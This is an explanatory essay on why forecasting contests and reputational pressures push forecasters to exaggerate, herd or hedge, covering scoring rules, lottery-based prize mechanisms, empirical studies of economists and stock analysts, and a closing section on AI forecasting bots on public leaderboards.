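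The question closest to 50% is the best one to gamble on because honest forecasts score so poorly there. An honest 50% always scores 0.25, while a report of 100% scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When the gamble works, the forecaster gains 0.25 on everyone who reported 50%. Someone who always reported the true probability would need 25 questions to expect the same lead over a rival who was always ten percentage points off.

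### Whether more questions restore honesty

Sempere and Lawsen found that forecasters gained much less from distorting their answer to a single question once a contest had about ten questions. Organisers often hope that a long contest will make honesty the best strategy. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) remarks in passing that honesty is best in the long run, which is correct for the expected score. But the paper also shows that the best forecasters may have almost no chance of coming first in a contest of 100 questions, even if nobody lies.

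Aldous simulated contests on questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. A contestant with an error of ten points states a probability that is ten points too high or too low, at random, on each question. In contests between two people, the more accurate one won about 75% of the time when their error was five points smaller, and about 90% of the time when it was ten points smaller. Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, with an error of about ten points, and the most accurate contestants never won.

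The most accurate contestants can lose a large contest because they make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so together they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. Less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and a few are lucky enough to have most of their errors point towards what actually happened. If 100 questions all have a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster's Brier scores add up to exactly 25 (lower is better). Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random for each question has an expected total of 26, but luck typically moves it by about 1 in either direction, so they have around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 100 such people enter, the chance that none of them beats the perfect forecaster is less than one in a million.

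The paradox depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestant an error of five points or more, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though less reliably than one might expect. The model also assumes that people's errors are unrelated. In practice, people read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer get lucky independently. Aldous suggested that the Good Judgment Project's practice of promoting its top scorers deserved some scrutiny, but the superforecasters' scores held up in later years.

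Even with 100 questions, a near-perfect forecaster who wanted to win Aldous's tournament would do better by adding some errors on purpose. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which no number of questions makes honesty the best strategy. In that case the distortion is in the opposite direction, because a forecaster who is far ahead gains by hedging.

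One forecaster knows the true chance of every event, and the rivals know nothing and say 50% each time. Suppose the likelier outcome of each event has a 90% chance. The rivals score 0.25 on every question. If the informed forecaster gives the likelier outcome a probability $r$, and a share $w$ of the events turn out the other way, her average score is $(1-w)(1-r)^2 + wr^2$. This beats 0.25 when

$$w < \frac{3}{4} - \frac{r}{2}.$$

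If she honestly reports 90%, she wins as long as fewer than 30% of the events go against her. If she reports 70%, she wins with up to 40% against her. The hedged forecast wins whenever the honest one does, and in some other cases too. These thresholds do not depend on the number of questions. Monroe and colleagues prove that, with 32 or more questions, reporting 70% is better than any strategy that stays within about four points of her beliefs on average, provided her rivals are also nearly honest. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest.

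However, she gains very little from hedging. With 32 questions, knowing more than her rivals is already enough to win almost every time. Against rivals who say exactly 50%, she would lose about one contest in 1,200 if she is honest and about one in 180,000 if she hedges. Both rates fall further with more questions. Hedging also worsens her expected Brier score by 0.04 per question, so if she cares at all about how her score looks to other people, she will probably stay honest.

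The other result is more encouraging for organisers. Monroe and colleagues prove that two forecasters will stay close to honest if they are evenly matched and cannot predict each other's reports well. Roughly, each must give themselves between a 20% and an 80% chance of winning. The lead from all the other questions could then fall almost anywhere within a wide range, so a slightly better score on any one question raises the chance of winning proportionally. A forecaster who wants to win should therefore aim for the best expected score, which means reporting honestly. The largest distortion shrinks as questions are added, but only while both forecasters still have a realistic chance of winning. If one of them is better, a long contest will make that clear, and the conditions for honesty will no longer hold.

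Real contests tend to have a group of good forecasters and a long tail of weaker ones. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the good ones will still exaggerate, because each has to beat the best score among all the others, and luck makes that score higher than any one rival could expect to get. They also conjecture that the best forecaster will usually win a long contest anyway. If so, the usual rule may be good enough for an organiser who wants to find talent, but not for one who wants to use the probabilities. One easy remedy they suggest is to show less on the leaderboard while a contest is running, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to distort their forecasts.

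### Prizes that grow with the square of the score

Many rewards fall between a prize for the winner alone and a payment in proportion to the score. Metaculus tournaments, for example, divide prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score. A short calculation shows when this encourages forecasters to exaggerate their probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster expects a total of $T$ points from the other questions, and on one more question the forecaster and all the rivals believe 50%. An honest report adds nothing. A report of 60% adds 18.2 points if the event happens and subtracts 22.3 if it doesn't, for an average loss of 2.0 points. But the expected square of the total changes by about $415 - 4.1T$, where the 415 comes from the extra spread in the results. Exaggerating therefore raises the expected square if $T$ is below about 100 and lowers it if $T$ is higher. For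 small exaggerations, the break-even total is 100 points whatever the forecaster believes.

This leaves out the rule that negative totals earn nothing, and the effect on the rivals' shares. But it supports Metaculus' description of the method as essentially proper when there are enough questions. Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate in a short tournament or when their edge over the crowd is small, but not when their total is several hundred points.

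### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues looked for rules that award a single prize and still make honesty the best strategy. They proved that honesty cannot be strictly better than every alternative if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. When there is one event and the rivals' forecasts are fixed, a forecaster's report can have only four results, which are that it always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many probabilities to report, many of them must lead to the same result, and a forecaster who believes one of these has no reason to report it rather than another.

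This does not by itself show that a fixed rule must cause large distortions, since a rule that always gives the prize to the oldest entrant gives nobody a reason either to lie or to be honest. But it did lead Witkowski and colleagues to try adding chance. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF) works as follows for one event with $n$ forecasters.

1. Give each forecaster a score $S_i$ of one minus their Brier score, so that higher is better and every score lies between 0 and 1.
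2. Start everybody with an equal chance of winning, $1/n$.
3. Raise or lower each person's chance according to how their score compares with the average of the others:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(S_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} S_j\right).$$

4. Draw the winner using these chances.

The chances always add up to 1, because every point that one forecaster gains comes from the others. A forecaster controls only their own proper score in $f_i$, so an honest report gives them the best chance of winning. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also make the chances add up to 1, but an honest report would no longer always give the best chance of winning, because the sum depends on what happens.

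Under ELF, an honest forecast gives Ruth a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't, or 50.5% overall by her own beliefs. Exaggerating to 95% lowers that to 49.4%, so honesty is now the better strategy, but only by about one percentage point. The penalty for a given exaggeration is also divided by the number of entrants. In a contest with 442 people, the same exaggeration would lower her chance by about 0.005 percentage points. Few people would notice such a small incentive to be honest, and the incentive to spend an evening on research is even smaller.

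With several events, ELF averages each person's chances of winning over all of them. This keeps honesty strictly best even when the events are related, but it can never give anyone more than twice an equal chance of winning. In a contest with 100 people, a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time, however many questions there were. Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a version called I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Honesty is strictly best if forecasters regard the events as unrelated, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. Ranking everyone by the number of lotteries they won keeps the same incentives.

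ELF needs a score with a worst possible value, so it cannot work with the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly honest contest can favour forecasters in the order that the logarithmic score would rank them.

Play-money sites have a similar problem if they reward the richest trader, since a trader who is behind may gamble to catch up. Witkowski and colleagues point out that a site could instead pick the winner at random, with each trader's chance proportional to their balance. Traders would then want the highest expected balance, although someone who cared only about that would stake everything on any favourable price, which is much riskier than Kelly betting. Hypermind shares prizes in proportion to profits, which has a similar effect among the traders who qualify.

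### How many questions the lotteries need

I-ELF adds so much luck that identifying the best forecaster takes a very long contest. If 100 people forecast 100 questions, and one is perfect while the other 99 are completely certain and wrong every time, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each question's lottery and expects to win two. Each of the others expects to win about one, but with 99 of them, on average about two will win four or more, so the contest would usually go to someone who was wrong about every question.

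Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number of questions I-ELF needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. Under the usual rule, if everybody were honest, it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, so going from 100 people to 10,000 would roughly double it. They then found a lottery that keeps forecasters nearly honest and for which the number of questions needed also grows only logarithmically. It adds up each forecaster $i$'s scores to get a total $Q_i$, then picks the winner with a chance proportional to $e^{\eta Q_i}$.

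The organiser chooses $\eta$, which controls how much the result depends on luck. If $\eta$ is large, the top scorer nearly always wins, so forecasters are again tempted to gamble. If it is close to zero, everybody has nearly the same chance. When $\eta$ is small, one question changes a forecaster's chance of winning almost in proportion to their score on it, so the best report is close to the honest one. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than $4\eta$ away from a forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. Adding random noise to the total scores and choosing the highest has a similar effect.

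The rules can be compared by how many questions their guarantees require. Suppose a contest has 442 entrants, as Kaggle's did in 2017, and the organiser wants to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. That is a loose standard, since someone who is 30 percentage points off on every question comes within 0.1 of a perfect forecaster. The guarantee requires about 1,800 questions under the usual rule if everyone is honest, about 196,000 under Frongillo and colleagues' lottery, and about 2.3 million under I-ELF. At this setting, the lottery's $\eta$ is 0.0025, and nobody has a reason to report a probability more than one percentage point from their belief.

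These are worst-case figures, and real contests might need far fewer questions. But the lottery would still be a poor way to identify talent in a typical tournament. Over 100 questions, someone whose average Brier score is 0.1 better than a rival's leads by 10 points, which makes them only 2.5% more likely to win than the rival when $\eta$ is 0.0025. An organiser could choose a larger $\eta$ and accept more distortion. But Frongillo and colleagues also see a reason to choose a smaller one, because people may waste effort working out how to gain from even a small departure from honesty.

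They described Kaggle's contest as having the equivalent of 2,278 events, the number of possible pairings of 68 teams. But a knockout tournament of 68 teams has only 67 games, so Kaggle could score at most 67 of each entrant's forecasts. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that the lottery keeps its guarantee if each event is strongly related to a limited number of others, but the number of questions needed grows with the square of that limit. This matters in practice because forecasting tournaments often ask several questions about the same war or election.

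### Scoring forecasters against the best of their rivals

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, attribute the distortion to scoring forecasts against outcomes, which are a noisy guide to probabilities. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88 despite an excellent forecast. They prove that if an organiser could score people against the true probabilities, honesty would be an equilibrium under a wide range of assumptions about what forecasters know, even with a single prize. They also prove that the less noisy the standard, the more likely the best forecaster is to win.

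Nobody knows the true probabilities, so WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd") estimates them from the other contestants' forecasts. The version that Srinivasan and colleagues prefer takes these steps for each forecaster.

1. Set that person's own forecasts aside and rank everyone else by Brier score.
2. Average the forecasts of the best few percent on each question.
3. Add up the squared gaps between the person's forecasts and these averages.

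The person with the smallest total wins, with no random draw. In the example, if the best rivals averaged 4%, the person who said 6% would get a penalty of only 0.0004.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on past forecasts from the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest (50 questions and 1,683 people who had answered all of them) and from a tournament run by IARPA (58 questions and 304 people). They repeatedly scored everyone on a random sample of 5 to 40 questions, then compared those scores with people's Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores from the sample predicted the Brier scores on the other ten questions better than Brier scores from the sample did. A contest using WOMAC could therefore identify good forecasters with fewer questions, which none of the lotteries can offer.

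The case that WOMAC rewards honesty is weaker. The proof covers scoring against the true probabilities, not against an estimate made from other people's forecasts, and old data cannot show how people would behave under a new rule. Witkowski and colleagues' theorem also applies to WOMAC, because it involves no chance, so it cannot make honesty strictly best for every possible belief. People might also try to guess what the top forecasters will say. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the top forecasters are at the top because they were right about real events, so guessing their forecasts well should mean guessing the truth well.

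That reply does not help someone who knows something the others don't. Suppose a forecaster says 90%, the best rivals average 20%, and the event happens. The usual Brier score gives a penalty of 0.01, while WOMAC gives 0.49. A forecaster who expected this would report closer to 20%, and the organiser would lose the most valuable forecast. The danger is smaller when good forecasters mostly share the same information, as many users of public forecasting sites probably do.

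### Why organisers keep the usual rule

| Rule | Is honesty the best strategy? | Questions for the guarantee above | Random draw? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | No | About 1,800 if everyone is honest | No | Standard |
| ELF | Yes, even with related events | No number is enough | Yes | None known |
| I-ELF | Yes, if events are unrelated | About 2.3 million | Yes | None known |
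| Frongillo and colleagues' lottery | Nearly, to within one point | About 196,000 | Yes | None known |
| WOMAC | Not proved | No figure, but it needed fewer than the usual rule in two tests | No | Tests on past data |

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition had ever used ELF or the lottery from Frongillo and colleagues. They attributed this partly to the random draw. A contestant with the best score would understandably resent losing a prize to a lottery, and a sponsor would not want to explain that outcome.

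Lotteries have a further weakness when the reward is reputation. Sempere and Lawsen point out that if forecasters care more about a high rank than about the prize, drawing the prize at random does not remove the reason to exaggerate. Readers will admire the person with the highest score, whoever wins the draw. Publishing only the I-ELF ranking would not prevent this if the site also showed people's forecasts, because anyone could work out the Brier scores. Forecasters who compete on many sites can also publicise only their best results.

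Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, perhaps with larger cash prizes to make up for the lost prestige. This could work for a contest with a budget, but a site whose only reward is reputation would have nothing left to offer. Its most practical option is to rank people on many questions and avoid drawing attention to whoever is first. Sempere and Lawsen's other suggestion, to give more lottery tickets for better scores, has the same trade-off as the choice of $\eta$. If the number of tickets hardly depends on the score, people have little reason to do more than copy the crowd, and if it depends on the score too steeply, they again have a reason to gamble.

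### When gamed forecasts make a better average

Averaging distorted forecasts can give a more accurate result than averaging honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, who showed this for forecasters who share some public information and each have some private information.

Suppose ten people forecast a quantity such as next year's inflation. Each has the same public estimate and a private estimate of their own, and all eleven estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1. An honest forecaster gives the two estimates equal weight. When the organiser averages the ten forecasts, the private errors mostly cancel out, but the public error remains because every forecast shares it. The expected squared error of the average is 0.275. If each person instead gives the private estimate three quarters of the weight to stand out, the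 expected squared error of each forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.625, but that of the average falls to 0.119.

The benefit depends on how the organiser combines the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues note that the best modern methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. An organiser who pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, as the Good Judgment Project did, may overshoot if people have already exaggerated, and will find it hard to correct for this without knowing who exaggerated and on which questions. Random gambling, unlike leaning on private information, adds only noise to an average. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulation, the most successful contestants gambled this way, moving one forecast to 0% or 100% at random.

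## When an audience judges the forecaster

Many forecasters have an audience that hasn't agreed in advance how to score them. When a bank's economist publishes a growth forecast, the bank's managers, clients and reporters form their own opinions of how much the economist knows, and they can compare the forecast with what happened. Those opinions are the economist's reputation, which can bring a better job or more clients. Even if the audience reasons perfectly and only wants to know which forecasters are good, the economist may have a reason to be dishonest.

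### Why an honest forecast can look bad

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse an expert who wants to seem well informed. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it affects the speaker only through how listeners respond.

Suppose everybody agrees that an event is 80% likely. Nora also has private evidence, which points to either yes or no. Half of all forecasters are able, with evidence that is right 90% of the time, and the other half are weak, with evidence that is right only 50% of the time. Nora doesn't know which kind she is, so she treats her evidence as 70% reliable. This time it says no. Her honest forecast is still that the event will probably happen:

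$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 0.63.$$

If Nora's evidence had pointed to yes, her honest forecast would have been 90%, so an audience that expects honesty can tell from a forecast of 63% that her evidence pointed to no. When the outcome is known, they check whether that evidence was right. If it was, they raise the chance that she is able from 50% to 64%, and if it was wrong, they lower it to 17%. Nora thinks "no" has only a 37% chance of being right, so if she is honest, she expects them to give her, on average, a 34% chance of being able. If she says 90%, they will think her evidence pointed to yes, and she expects 47%, so she says 90%.

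If Nora forecast honestly, the audience would have good reason to lower its opinion of her ability. Evidence that contradicts a well-founded consensus is more likely to come from a weak forecaster, and given what Nora has seen, the chance that she is able is exactly 34%.

A sensible audience will realise that Nora would say 90% regardless of her evidence, and will ignore her. It will still think the event is 80% likely and will learn nothing about her ability. Its expected Brier score will be 0.16, compared with 0.143 if her reports were honest. If Nora were rewarded by Brier score, she would be honest, because she would expect a score of 0.23 from saying 63% and a worse score of 0.31 from saying 90%.

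In this model, Nora is honest only if the consensus probability of the event is between 30% and 70%, which is when her evidence is at least as reliable as the consensus. If everybody thought the event was 60% likely, evidence for no would lower her estimate to 39%, so announcing "no" would give her the best chance of looking right.

### Forecasting a number

Honesty is harder to sustain when evidence comes in degrees. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, outside rare special cases, an expert with such evidence will not reveal all of it. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) applies the idea to economists who forecast a quantity such as growth.

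Suppose the consensus is 2% growth, an economist's private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. Clients who trust it can work out that the private evidence pointed to 4%. But the economist expects growth of 3%, and so expects that evidence to look one point too high. The economist would expect to look more able if clients thought the evidence pointed to 3%, and a forecast of 2.5% would give them that impression. Moving a forecast towards the consensus to look able to an audience is called herding.

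Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecast literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen find an equilibrium in which the economist can credibly say only whether the evidence is above or below the consensus. By their formula, this reduces clients' expected squared error by 64% as much as an honest forecast would.

A contest for attention pushes forecasters away from the consensus instead of toward it. Suppose newspapers write about whoever came closest, and forecasters who are equally close share the publicity. If growth turns out far from the consensus, few forecasters will have predicted it, so each one who did gets more attention. With a very large number of contestants, the economist in the example reports 3.24%. Clients who understand the contest can still infer the private evidence of 4% from that forecast, but they cannot recover the information a herding economist leaves out.

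### Copying whoever spoke first

Herding can be worse when forecasters make their forecasts one after another. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore their own valuable information. In their model, one manager decides after seeing another's choice. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, even when it is misleading, while weak ones see only noise. If two managers disagree, employers suspect that at least one of them is weak. If both make the same mistake, employers may conclude that they were able but unlucky.

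*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that herding can happen even when able managers don't see the same evidence. Suppose everybody thinks an event is 60% likely, and each forecaster has independent evidence that is 70% reliable. The first forecaster is honest and says yes, which raises the agreed probability to 78%. The second forecaster is then in Nora's position and says yes regardless of their own evidence, as do all the others. A reader who hears ten forecasters say yes, and assumes that each is reporting independent evidence, will put the chance above 99.9%. The correct figure is still 78%, because only the first forecast contained any information.

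If everyone had started at 50%, the first yes would have raised the probability to exactly 70%, and the second forecaster would have been indifferent between honesty and copying. Scharfstein and Stein assumed a special case of this kind, so they needed correlated evidence to produce herding.

### When forecasters herd and when they stand out

Herding depends on forecasters being unsure of their own ability. If Nora knew she was able, evidence for no would lower her estimate from 80% to 31%, and she would say no. Weak forecasters with evidence for no would sometimes say no too, because disagreeing with a strong consensus makes them look confident. More generally, able forecasters hold unusual views more often, so a forecaster may exaggerate to look able.

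| Condition | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong public evidence, and a forecaster unsure of their own ability | Herding | Contrary private evidence is probably wrong |
| Other forecasters have already spoken | Herding | Their forecasts strengthen the consensus |
| The forecaster knows their own ability | Often exaggeration | Able people hold unusual views more often |
| Forecasters who were right share the attention | Exaggeration | Fewer rivals are right when the result is unusual |
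| No public evidence | Honesty | There is no consensus to move towards or away from |

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines a forecaster's desire to look skilled and desire for attention in one model. The two motives can cancel out and leave an honest forecast, but only at one exact balance.

### Economists whose names appear in print

Lamont tested whether economists' forecasts change as their reputations grow (*Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, 2002). He used the forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation that *Business Week* published every year under economists' names. According to *The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996), the sample covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models from 1971 to 1992. Lamont argued that if economists cared only about accuracy, their age should not affect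 how far they strayed from the consensus.

For each extra decade of experience, economists' growth forecasts were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, in a period when growth was often only 2% or 3%. The forecasts also became less accurate. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little. The shift was greatest among 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names and presumably gained most from publicity. Lamont concluded that a good call helps a reputation more than a bad one hurts it. This fits the theory that forecasters are in a contest for attention, but 11 people is a small group.

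Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of age. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradict Lamont's. That survey does not publish forecasters' names, so participants cannot use their forecasts to impress the public.

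However, anonymity may not make people honest. Marinovic and colleagues cite people in the industry who say economists often send the anonymous survey the same forecasts they have prepared for publication. They found that forecasts in the anonymous survey varied more than those in *Business Week*.

Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied economists whose names and employers appear beside their forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*, using forecasts of interest rates from 1982 to 2002 and of the yen from 1989. They found no tendency for economists to become more extreme with age. But independent forecasters made more extreme predictions than those at banks and securities firms, which supports Lamont's point about publicity. They cite a study of another survey that also found an effect of employer but not of age. A forecaster's employer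 therefore seems to be a better guide to exaggeration than experience.

### Stock analysts and their employers

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus, even when those forecasts were as accurate as other analysts'. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew the risk.

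Researchers in these studies cannot always tell why an analyst left. Analysts who disappear from the industry's database of forecasts may have been dismissed, but some have moved to investment funds, and those analysts forecast about as well as the colleagues who stay. If bold analysts are more likely to make that move, the data will overstate the penalty for boldness.

Employers may also want something other than accuracy. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make such a move. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm was helping to sell, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more. An analyst in that position can improve their reputation with their employer by misleading investors.

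Analysts who have already taken an unusual position may also be reluctant to give it up. IR Magazine's *When sell-side analysts refuse to admit they're wrong* (2011) describes research on forecasts from January 1990 to March 2008 for companies whose results had differed sharply from the consensus. Katherine Milkman, one of the researchers, said that analysts who had been far from the consensus in the wrong direction dug in further than colleagues who had been closer to it. A forecast far from the consensus therefore doesn't always reflect new private evidence.

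### Separating herding from shared information

Analysts may make similar forecasts because they have read the same reports, not because they are herding. Researchers can tell the difference by checking how often results are above or below the forecasts. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share, and an analyst thinks earnings are equally likely to be above or below $2.20. If the analyst honestly forecasts $2.20, actual earnings should be higher than the forecast about half the time, however much of the evidence is public. They will be higher more than half the time if the analyst herds and forecasts $2.10, and less than half the time if the analyst exaggerates and forecasts $2.30.

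Marinovic and colleagues report that Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati ran this test in 2006 and found that analysts exaggerated. Chen and Jiang had also found, with a related method, that analysts gave too much weight to their private evidence. But Jegadeesh and Kim found in 2010 that share prices moved more when an analyst's recommendation was further from the consensus. This would make sense if investors believed that analysts usually herded, and so took a rare disagreement seriously.

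Marinovic and colleagues also estimated the size of the distortion from 1,318 *Business Week* growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, about twice the honest weight of 0.13. This result is fragile because the model assumes that the consensus starts from the same growth rate every year, so it treats a shared cut in forecasts before a recession as noise in private evidence. The model implies that forecasts for the same year should have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but the actual figure averaged 0.84. By a rough calculation, using the actual figure would raise the honest weight to 0.33. The forecasters' weight of 0.27 would then be too low, which would point to herding.

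Forecasters can exaggerate even when they aren't trying to impress an audience. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically over-react to news. Their data include the anonymous survey from Philadelphia, where publicity can't explain the over-reaction. Some forecasters may sincerely believe their evidence is better than it is.

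Laboratory experiments remove some of this uncertainty, because the experimenter knows what evidence each person received. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, some participants reported on an uncertain event and others judged how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the event was more uncertain. But many told the truth even when lying would have served them better, and the judges gave too much weight to whether a report turned out to be right. Judges like these would give someone in Nora's position even more reason to herd, because the consensus is more likely to turn out right than her own evidence.

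### Vague forecasts

A forecaster can also protect a reputation by making a forecast too vague to score. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 American intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

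If the attack had happened, a forecast of 80% would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 20% a score of 0.64 (lower is better). The phrase is compatible with both forecasts, so its writers could claim afterward to have meant whichever looked better. An economist who can credibly say only that growth will be above the consensus is in a different position, because clients can at least check that claim.

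Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, prevented this in the study he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to assign probabilities to specified outcomes. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it, or no change. The experts forecast less accurately than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

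The experts the media consulted most were also more overconfident, so the audience did not favour the most accurate people. When their forecasts failed, many experts argued that they had nearly been right or that the event would still happen later. Such excuses can be valid, but an audience can't judge them from a single forecast. With many numerical forecasts, it can check whether the predicted events happened as often as the expert said they would.

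### Forecasts that change over time

An election forecaster may publish a new probability every day for months, but there is only one result. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) examines how an employer should use such a series to hire only good forecasters. The employer can commit in advance to a hiring rule that depends on every prediction and on the result. Forecasters care only about being hired.

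Deb, Pai and Said prove that, among rules without a random draw, an employer's best rule is to judge a forecaster on a single prediction, made at a well-chosen time. This ignores the changes between predictions, even though good forecasters get better evidence and should move towards the right answer sooner. The problem is that forecasters who know the employer is watching the changes will adjust them. If the employer likes steady predictions, they will hold back news that should have changed their minds, and if it likes early, decisive moves, weak forecasters will make them without any evidence.

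An example shows why the time matters. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win, and each forecaster gets one new piece of evidence a week. This evidence points to the eventual winner 80% of the time for good forecasters and 60% of the time for weak ones. Each forecaster backs the candidate favoured by most of their evidence so far.

| Weeks of evidence | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Gap |
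|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 51 | Nearly 100% | 93% | 7 points |

Even a good forecaster knows little after one week, and a weak one has almost caught up after a year. The fifth week is the best time for the test, but a weak forecaster would still pass more than two thirds of the time. An employer who can wait for several elections will learn much more.

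The rule also has a drawback for readers, because a forecaster has no reason to keep predictions up to date after the fifth week if only that week's prediction counts. A site that wants useful forecasts every day may prefer to score them every day, even if this makes it slightly worse at finding talented forecasters.

### What publishing a scored record changes

Nora lied because her audience was trying to work out the quality of her evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that honesty becomes the best strategy if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters by the size of their errors. A public record under a proper scoring rule comes close to such a commitment. Revealing contrary evidence no longer hurts her in itself, and she cannot claim later that "might" meant 80%.

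The audience has to judge by the score alone, though. A client who wants to hire the ablest forecaster can see that Nora's 63% means her evidence pointed to no, and may hold it against her. This matters less with a long record, because abler forecasters eventually score better. But an economist who makes one growth forecast a year will have only 20 results after 20 years. In the earlier example, it took about 340 questions to tell apart two forecasters whose errors differed by ten percentage points, so a client has good reason to look at other signs of ability.

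Publishing a record also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The *Wall Street Journal* has printed its panelists' names beside their forecasts for decades, and later began to discuss their accuracy. Mitchell and Pearce found that most of the panel forecast less accurately than a rule that assumes no change. Yet the newspaper did not choose its panel by past performance, because it wanted a broad mix of economists and the chief economists of the largest financial firms. A brokerage that profits from optimism can likewise see how accurate its analysts are and still promote the optimists.

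## AI forecasters on public leaderboards

When an AI system tops a forecasting leaderboard, its developers receive the money and praise, whereas an economist gains or suffers personally from a published record. A good record can therefore affect the system's forecasts only through what its developers do. They can compare several versions of a system and then keep, tune or publish whichever ranks highest. They can train a model with the score as the reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Or they can tell a finished agent in its instructions that its record matters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows something close to this in the prompt for the site's own bots, which opens by describing the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job.

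### What the makers of bots can win

Metaculus' main contest for AI systems is the FutureEval bot tournament, which runs three times a year. Each season has 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus also offers $1,000 for each MiniBench, a two-week contest of about 60 questions that software writes and resolves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let entrants use their models for free.

In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus opened one question every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. It ranked the bots by their total Peer scores, counting only the forecast in place at the close. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 18.3 points a question, close to the winner's 18.9, but finished fifth because it had answered 60 fewer questions. Luck also had a lot to do with the order, since the top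 ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points and each average had a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Hobbyists built seven of those ten bots.

People and bots can both enter the Metaculus Cup, which has $5,000 in prizes for autumn 2026, but bots cannot win money. The Cup itself therefore offers a bot's maker only a rank. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters and has accepted outside entries since October 2025.

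A high rank also serves as advertising for companies that sell forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes paying the startup FutureSearch $8 for one forecast. The founder of another startup told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Anyone who can do that has little need for a share of $50,000, but a company that sells forecasts needs customers to believe in its record. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, notes that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their accuracy.

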